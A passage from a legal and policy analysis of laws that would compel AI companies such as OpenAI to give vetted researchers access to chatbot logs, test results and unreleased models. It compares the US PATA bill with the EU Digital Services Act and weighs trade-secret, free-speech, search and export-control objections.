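OpenAI would also know less about the project than Dailymotion did about the one it approved. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) explains that an earlier draft of the delegated act required an abstract of the research. Critics feared that companies could use the abstract to tamper with the data. Under the final rules, the published summary need only give the topic, the company and the data requested. That makes it harder for a company to guess which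 results would embarrass it, though the topic alone may be a strong hint.

The unreleased version would be much harder to get, since OpenAI could object that it is not yet part of the service. This objection fits neither ground for an amendment request, so a court might have to settle it.

The team might do better to ask for OpenAI's own test results. The delegated act lists tests of new features before deployment among its examples of data. If OpenAI had already tested the new version in long conversations, the team could request the scores. If it had not, it could truthfully reply that the data did not exist. Companies that tested less would have less to hand over, though the DSA partly limits this incentive by requiring services to assess their own risks.

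If OpenAI disagreed with the ruling on its amendment request, it could ask for mediation within five working days. The regulator could decline. If it accepted, the two sides would have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin talks, and at most 40 more to reach an agreement. OpenAI would pay all the costs of mediation, and the team could take part only if the regulator invited it. If the talks failed, the regulator's last decision would stand.

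Seiling and colleagues calculate that the stages can take up to 175 working days in total. Ignoring public holidays, a team that applied on January 4, 2027 could wait until early September, by which time OpenAI might have released the version the team wanted to study. The process could take even longer, because the regulator can extend its review of the application if it gives reasons, and OpenAI can go to court at any point.

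Other rules make it harder for OpenAI to stall the research. If OpenAI were slow to answer questions about its amendment request, the regulator would still have to decide within 15 days, using the information it had. OpenAI could not restrict the team's analysis software unless the regulator's terms allowed it. If the team had to work on a protected server, the server's operator would have to provide enough computing power for the research.

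The team would probably get statistics from some of the logs, perhaps only from conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. It might also get the results of any tests OpenAI had already run on the new version.

The main differences between the two laws are as follows:

| Possible objection | PATA, 2023 text | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| The owner does not have the data | Ground of appeal | Ground for amendment |
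| Access would weaken security | Ground of appeal, if the risk is significant | Ground for amendment, if the risk is significant |
| Access would harm users' privacy | Ground of appeal, if the risk is significant | Not named, but private conversations may count as confidential information |
| Access would reveal trade secrets | Not a ground; the FTC checks before publication | Ground for amendment, if the risk is significant |
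| The project is too much work | Not a ground; the NSF considers it before approval | Not a ground; the request must be proportionate |
| The question is unwelcome | Not a ground | Not a ground |
| Must the owner offer an alternative? | No | Yes |

The DSA's duty to offer an alternative would be worth copying into PATA. An owner that has to describe a workable method can't as easily use security as a pretext for refusing, and that description gives researchers something to negotiate about.

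### A mandate that needs the owner's consent

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed mandated access with the company's consent. According to NTIA's notes, the access might take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The consent should come from the provider, which supplies the model, according to one note, and from the deployer, which offers the model to users, according to another. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. But if another company built a companion app on OpenAI's model and the consent had to come from the deployer, that company could perhaps admit researchers OpenAI would rather keep out.

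OpenAI would decide whether to give the team studying ChatGPT access, and it could object to anything. If it agreed, the team might be able to test the unreleased version in a sandbox. The team would be less likely to get user logs, since the proposal concerns evaluating models. If OpenAI refused, the team would go back to using its API credits.

If a law requires the owner's consent for each research project, it does not compel the owner to admit anyone, because the owner can still refuse them all. A law could instead require every large owner to build a sandbox and publish its rules for admission. The owner would then have a real duty to provide the facility, but a critic might still never be allowed to use it.

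A research law could also bar model owners from unreasonably withholding consent, as leases often bar landlords from doing when a tenant wants to sublet. The law could let a vetting body decide what was unreasonable. OpenAI could then refuse a program that leaked private conversations, but could not refuse a team merely because it disliked the team's question. This would be a mandate, and in practice it would be very close to a backstop.

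Companies would probably oppose the softer version less, it would raise fewer constitutional and property disputes, and researchers might get more help from engineers who had agreed to work with them. Owners could still face some pressure to grant access if they had to publish their reasons for refusing. But the rule would be least useful to researchers whose findings an owner feared most, and those are the researchers a backstop is meant to help. Another group quoted by NTIA, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, asked the government to "mandate access to the technical infrastructure" of important AI systems, and the quoted recommendation does not mention consent.

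The team's prospects under each set of rules would be roughly these:

| Rules | Who decides on the question | User logs | Unreleased version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | OpenAI | Only if OpenAI agrees | Only if OpenAI agrees |
| PATA extended to models | NSF | Statistics, probably | Test results, if the law covers them |
| DSA | Coimisiún na Meán | Statistics, at least for web searches | Existing test results at most |
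| Consent-based mandate | OpenAI | Unlikely | In a sandbox, if OpenAI agrees |

### When researchers can turn to the law

Lawmakers must also decide when a researcher may use the compulsory route. They could make researchers ask the owner first and let them appeal to a vetting body if the owner refuses. They could let researchers use either route from the start, or compel access only for listed topics.

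#### Asking the owner first

Under this arrangement, the team would send its proposal to OpenAI and go to the vetting body only if OpenAI refused or offered too little. This comes closest to Beers and Toner's idea of a backstop. An owner would have some reason to agree early, because it could negotiate the timing and method directly.

The strength of that reason depends on how likely a refusal is to be overturned on appeal. Suppose a project costs OpenAI $20,000 in staff time if it agrees, and $30,000 if a vetting body forces it to take part. If half of all rejected teams appeal and 80% of them win, a refusal leads to compelled access 40% of the time. The expected cost of refusing is then $12,000, so OpenAI saves money by refusing. If appeals become easier and 90% of rejected teams appeal, the chance of compelled access rises to 72% and the expected cost to $21,600, so OpenAI would save money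 by agreeing.

The calculation changes for an awkward project, such as one that would also find a serious fault and cost OpenAI $100,000 in lost business. Agreeing would cost $120,000. Refusing would cost $130,000 if the team appealed and won, but nothing otherwise. If the chance of the team appealing and winning is 72%, the expected cost of refusing is $93,600, so OpenAI would refuse again. A penalty of about $37,000 for losing an appeal would cancel this advantage. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold more generally. Easy appeals may be enough to get harmless projects admitted early, while awkward ones also need a penalty for unjustified refusals.

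An owner could avoid the penalty by stalling an application instead of formally refusing it. Seiling and colleagues report that some platforms have stalled applications under the DSA's rule on public data, where services vet researchers themselves. In long exchanges, researchers had to keep narrowing their purposes and the data they wanted. Application forms ranged from eight questions at Snap to 55 at Meta, which also asked for a phone number and date of birth.

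A deadline would help. If OpenAI had not made an adequate offer within 30 days, the law could treat that as a refusal. The vetting body would judge whether an offer was adequate, so OpenAI could not satisfy the law by sending the team some API credits. OpenAI should also have to preserve the relevant logs from the day it received the proposal, since the proposal gives it advance warning of what the team is looking for.

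#### Using either route from the start

Under the DSA's vetted route, researchers don't need a refusal from the service before they apply. If the data is available elsewhere, the regulator considers whether the request is still justified, for instance because the other source is unreliable or in an unsuitable format. PATA is stricter, because it requires that the researcher have no other way to get the data.

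Owners would have to compete with the compulsory route. Since that route could take many months, OpenAI might attract the team by offering access within weeks, help from its engineers, or a look at the unreleased version. Researchers would benefit, provided the offer did not give OpenAI a right to review their findings. OpenAI might also ask the team to withdraw its official application in return for access, then provide less than it promised. The law could prevent this by letting the team keep its application open until it received the promised material.

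Drawn-out negotiations would do less harm here, because the official time limit would already be running. Owners would instead stall through appeals, mediation and court cases. The vetting body would also have more work, since it would receive some applications that the owner would have accepted anyway.

#### Compelling access for listed topics

A law could compel access only for research on listed subjects, such as children's safety, mental health and elections. The owner would gain little by refusing a project that clearly fell within the list, and might agree early to get better terms. The owner could also prepare standard data in advance. PATA's 2023 text would let the FTC require platforms to give certain data to all approved researchers, after considering whether this would be less burdensome than handling separate projects. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have to publish a yearly sample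 of anonymous statistics on long conversations about mental health.

Owners would have no more reason than they do now to agree to anything outside the list, and it could be unclear what falls outside it. The team, for example, wants to study false beliefs in general. A study of users who come to believe that their food is poisoned would fit under mental health, but a study of users who have the wrong date for a battle probably would not. OpenAI could spend months disputing whether the project qualified, and the team would be tempted to rewrite a good question to fit the list.

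Lists also go out of date, and companies would lobby over what they include. Seiling and colleagues describe the DSA's list of systemic risks as a minimum that regulators and researchers can expand. A research law could similarly let the vetting body add topics, with a short deadline for deciding whether a project is covered.

Lawmakers could combine these arrangements. The team could reasonably ask OpenAI for the logs first and wait 30 days, because old conversations do not change if OpenAI has to preserve them. The unreleased version is more urgent, so the team should be able to go straight to the vetting body. If OpenAI appealed, the vetting body could order it to keep a copy of that version, so the team could still compare it with the current one even if the release came first.

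## Constitutional and property limits on compelled access

An owner that loses before a vetting body can still challenge the law itself in court. If Congress extended PATA to AI models and the NSF approved the study of false beliefs in ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that the law took its property, forced it to speak, or let the government search its records without proper review. In Europe, it would rely on its right to property and its freedom to conduct a business. American courts have not yet ruled on a law like this, so the nearest precedents concern pesticides, cigarettes, farms and hotels.

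### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data to register its pesticides. It sued after Congress let the agency publish much of that data and use it to assess other companies' products.

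The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA must not publish trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | EPA may publish much of the safety data | No |

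Justice O'Connor dissented in part, because she thought that publishing the oldest data would be a taking too.

A research law should therefore state from the start what researchers may see and publish. If Congress promised complete secrecy to win companies' support and later let researchers publish more, the government might have to pay for secrets it had collected under that promise.

The same judgment explains why confidential access is safer than publication. An owner loses its trade secret if it shares the secret with people who have no duty to protect it, so researchers must be bound by that duty. The U.S. Supreme Court also said that use by others can destroy a secret's value. A researcher who studied OpenAI's training methods and then joined a competitor could destroy their value without publishing anything. The law should therefore forbid researchers from using what they learn for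 anything except the approved project.

AI model owners can cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down. The lead opinion found that publication would destroy the value of recipes the companies had carefully guarded, and that permission to keep selling a legal product was not enough in return. An AI owner could make the same argument about its weights, which cost far more to create than a cigarette recipe. But the tobacco companies faced publication, and a research law need not require owners to publish their weights or even let researchers copy them.

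A more recent case favours the government. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases and can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had published none. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about whether the law improperly compelled speech, but both rejected the claim that every publication would be a taking.

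Koh applied a flexible three-factor test, considering what the owner could reasonably have expected, how much value the owner would lose, and what kind of action the government had taken. She reasoned that drug companies should expect disclosure rules because governments have regulated their industry for over a century. Bea relied on a public-interest exception that had long been part of Oregon's trade secret law.

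Neither reason applies easily to AI, which has few such rules and no long history of them. A research law would be safer if it covered only models trained and logs recorded after it passed, since owners would then know the conditions in advance. The second factor could also support the law, because an owner that shares a secret under tight controls keeps most of the secret's value.

The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, one of their questions is whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade association, tells the Court that the ruling prevents drug companies from ever bringing a takings claim. That overstates the ruling, because Koh left room for a company to challenge the publication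 of a particular secret.

In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether it should take the case. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70–75% of cases after such a request. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law, but the estimate does not depend on which side is right.

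### Whether running code on a server is a right of entry

OpenAI would prefer to avoid the flexible test by arguing that the law lets outsiders onto its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had committed a physical taking by letting union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The government owes compensation for a physical taking even if the owner loses little.

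An owner could compare a researcher's program to an organiser on a farm, since both use property without the owner's consent. The owner could add that the Court does not limit physical takings to land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court applied that rule to a programme that made farmers give up part of their raisin crop.

The comparison has a weakness. The organisers walked onto the farms themselves, whereas in a remote query OpenAI's own staff would run the code and send back the answer, much as they would collect records for a subpoena. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that a former employee who sent unwanted emails to Intel's staff had not trespassed on its computers, because he had neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. That case was a private lawsuit, not a takings claim, but it suggests that judges may hesitate to treat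 electronic signals like people entering a farm. The drug companies did not claim a physical taking, so Koh and Bea did not have to decide how *Cedar Point* applies to information.

The outcome of the case could depend on the method of access. A supervised reading room at OpenAI's offices would be closest to *Cedar Point*, so a law should put such rooms on neutral premises. If OpenAI had to load its weights into an enclave rented by the vetting body, it could compare itself to the raisin farmers, although unlike them it would keep its property. The legally safest choice is for the owner to run approved code on its own machines.

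*Cedar Point* also treats businesses open to the public differently, and it allows health and safety inspections that are a condition of a permit. The first exception would help a rule that protected a researcher's ordinary ChatGPT account. The second would be less useful, because AI companies generally do not need a permit to sell a model and a researcher is not a safety inspector.

Even if OpenAI won a takings claim, the usual remedy would be money. Renting eight AI chips for 100 hours at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $2,400, which a research fund could afford. OpenAI would ask for much more if the researcher could see its weights, because it could claim the value lost by no longer keeping them secret. Congress should therefore say who pays and let owners claim compensation afterwards, so that a dispute about the price does not stop the research.

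### Whether confidential access is speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts allow more compelled speech when it concerns a product for sale. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" services to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. States can generally require factual, uncontroversial statements of this kind if the requirement does not burden the speaker too much.

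Technology companies have had more success challenging laws about how they handle other people's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts. The Florida and Texas laws in that case also required platforms to explain why they removed particular posts, and the Court told lower courts to ask whether this requirement unduly burdened the platforms' expression. Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court considered these reports to be opinions on contested political subjects.

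A research law could avoid much of this because handing over an existing log may not be speech by the owner. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), where law schools challenged a law that cut federal funding from universities that kept military recruiters out. The Court said the law regulated what the schools had to do, not what they had to say. Few people would think OpenAI agreed with a user's claim about poisoned medicine just because it let a psychologist read the conversation.

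Owners can argue that information is itself protected. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on the sale and use of pharmacy records that showed what doctors prescribed. A disclosure rule can also fail even when the government is required to keep the information confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court rejected such a rule, which made charities give California the names of their major donors. The state had leaked some of the names and rarely used the lists in its investigations. That case was about freedom of association, but a vetting body that collected data it did not need would be open to the same criticism.

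A less familiar objection applies to laws that require access to a model without safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it expresses its values by training a model to refuse certain requests, as a platform does by removing certain posts. Such a law would then force it to produce text it had chosen not to produce. This argument seems weaker when one researcher reads the text in a secure room, since OpenAI could leave the public version unchanged.

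The Oregon case suggests that reporting duties are easier to defend when they require facts rather than explanations of company strategy. Koh upheld the whole reporting duty as a reasonable regulation of commercial speech. Bea thought the state could not make companies explain their pricing strategies, but he accepted duties to report prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market. partoftheappeal, in *What you don't know can hurt you*, reads the decision as reserving the strictest test for reports that demand political or ideological statements.

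A research law should therefore ask for records and test results and leave the interpretation to researchers. Suppose a political scientist wants to study disinformation in ChatGPT's answers about an election. A law that made OpenAI define disinformation and defend its policy would resemble the California law in *X Corp*, but if OpenAI only had to supply a sample of answers, the researcher could apply her own definition. Legislators should also be careful about limiting compelled access to listed topics, because a list of politically contested topics may look like an attempt to influence what models say.

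A more recent ruling on climate reports fits this distinction fairly well. In November 2026, the same appeals court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which usually involve more estimates and predictions.

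### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The closest current legal test for AI companies is a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 1, 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain personal information. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the deadline. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

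In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that dataset details could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too "generalized" and "abstract", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had not separated its own secrets from general knowledge in the field.

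xAI came closer on free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. But he did not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has rarely used outside misleading advertising. He chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

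xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a victory for xAI would not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

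xAI argues that California has offered no better reason for its training data disclosure law than "consumer curiosity", which courts generally consider insufficient (brief summarised in MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech and supports greater transparency, disagrees. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate facts about commercial products.

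A research law would have two advantages over AB 2013. The owner would not have to publish anything itself, and lawmakers could cite particular harms, such as chatbots that feed delusions, instead of a general interest in transparency. They should record evidence of those harms in the law, because a court applying *Central Hudson* will ask whether access would help reduce them.

An owner would, however, have a better case than xAI in one respect. Judge Bernal faulted xAI for speaking in generalities, but a researcher's request would name particular logs or parts of a model, so OpenAI could identify exactly which secret it stood to lose. An owner that can identify such a secret should be able to show it privately to the vetting body, which could change the terms of access before the dispute reached a court.

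### Searches without prior review

Los Angeles once required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand. Owners who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government and people acting for it, and a university researcher does not work for the police. But OpenAI would argue that the researcher was acting for the government, because an agency approved the researcher and threatened the company with a penalty. A law would be risky if it depended on a court ignoring these facts.

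Lawmakers can address the objection by giving the owner time to challenge a request before any penalty applies. The DSA already does this. PATA is more vulnerable to the objection because appeals go back to the agencies that approved the request, and courts cannot review the approval. Judges usually read bans on judicial review narrowly and allow constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly excluded them, but the owner might have to wait until it faced a penalty before bringing such a claim.

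It would be simpler to let the owner take an objection to an independent judge, perhaps one who works within an agency but had no part in the approval. If the owner had 10 working days to object and the judge had 20 to decide, the review would add about six weeks. The judge should consider only legal objections to the request, not whether the research is worthwhile.

Users might also object. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. People may care at least as much about the privacy of their chatbot conversations, so a research law should keep PATA's rule that no government body may seek the data from researchers.

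### Why European courts ask a different question

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, including intellectual property. But a law may limit either right if it serves a genuine public interest, goes no further than necessary and leaves the core of the right intact. Courts must also consider competing rights, including the freedoms of information and scientific research.

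American cases often depend on how a court classifies a law, because courts apply a much tougher test to physical takings and to laws that affect political speech. Under the Charter, the company can show that a law interferes with its rights and still lose, because the court then applies a proportionality test, which weighs the interference against the law's benefits.

*Sky Österreich* (2013) shows how the test can work for compelled access. Sky, a broadcaster, had bought exclusive Austrian television rights to European football matches. EU law required it to let other channels use short extracts in their news programmes and to charge them only the extra cost of giving them access to its signal, which was zero. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule because it served the public's access to information and limited the extracts in several ways. The court also noted that Sky had signed its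 contract after the EU adopted the rule, so Sky could not claim to have acquired its property rights free of that condition, and Monsanto lost part of its case for a similar reason.

In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. Amazon had argued that the extra duties, including giving researchers access to data, violated its rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business but found the interference justified.

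Trade secret law gives European owners little help against the DSA as a whole, because the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive treats acquiring or disclosing a secret as lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. An owner can still argue that a particular request is disproportionate. For instance, OpenAI would have a good case against handing over every ChatGPT conversation if a sample of 10,000 would answer the researcher's question.

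### Foreign researchers and export rules

National security law could stop an approved researcher from seeing a model even when the owner has no other objection. Under American export rules, if a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen who is not a permanent US resident, the government may treat this as an export to that person's country.

The rules for AI models have changed quickly, so an owner can't assume that a model that is unrestricted at the start of a project will stay that way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. A year later it used an export control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5.

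These rules would fit badly with PATA, under which applicants' citizenship is not a factor. The NSF could approve a Chinese citizen at an American university to study a model's weights, and export rules could require the owner to get a government licence before sharing them with that person. The usual exemption for academic research might not cover the weights, because it mainly protects results that scientists intend to publish, not secret technology a company gives them.

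European researchers could face a similar conflict. Ireland's regulator can order OpenAI to give a Dutch team access to data, but it cannot grant an American export licence. A request for the model's weights could therefore leave OpenAI unable to obey both governments, though a request for statistics from user logs probably would not.

A law could reduce these conflicts by limiting foreign researchers to remote queries whose results do not reveal controlled technology. If they need more access, the owner should have to apply promptly for a licence and should face no penalty while waiting for a decision. An owner that cites export rules should have to name the rule and the part of the project it blocks. The law should exempt models built for classified government work, since a civilian vetting body could not properly assess them.

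### Which objections could defeat the law

Most of these objections concern how an owner must give access, and careful drafting could answer them:

| Objection | Main precedent | Drafting choice | Danger to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | *Monsanto*; *Philip Morris v. Reilly* | Confidential access, with clear notice in advance | Moderate; high if researchers can publish secrets |
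| Right of entry | *Cedar Point* | Owner runs the approved code | Low for remote queries, higher for reading rooms |
| Compelled speech | *Zauderer*; *Moody v. NetChoice*; *X Corp.* | Existing records, not explanations or opinions | Low for logs, higher for internal policies |
| Search without review | *Patel* | Independent review before any penalty | Low |
| EU business and property rights | *Sky Österreich* | Requests limited to what the project needs | Low for the law, moderate for broad requests |
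| Export rules | US export regulations | Remote results, or a licence | Low for the law, high for some foreign researchers |

A broad Supreme Court ruling on compelled speech would be the greatest threat to an American research law. If the Court applied its strictest test whenever the government made a company share information about its products, few requests for non-public data would be likely to survive. Morgan reports that xAI filed a brief in the Oregon drug case warning that a victory for the state would let governments demand almost any information that might interest consumers. A broad ruling for the companies could also threaten many older reporting rules, which gives the Court a reason to rule narrowly.

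Under a broad takings ruling, researchers could still get access, but the government might have to pay model owners whatever a court thought their secrets were worth. That might be very little for a table of percentages from user logs, but the potential bill for a leading model's weights could be large enough to make Congress leave weights out of the law.
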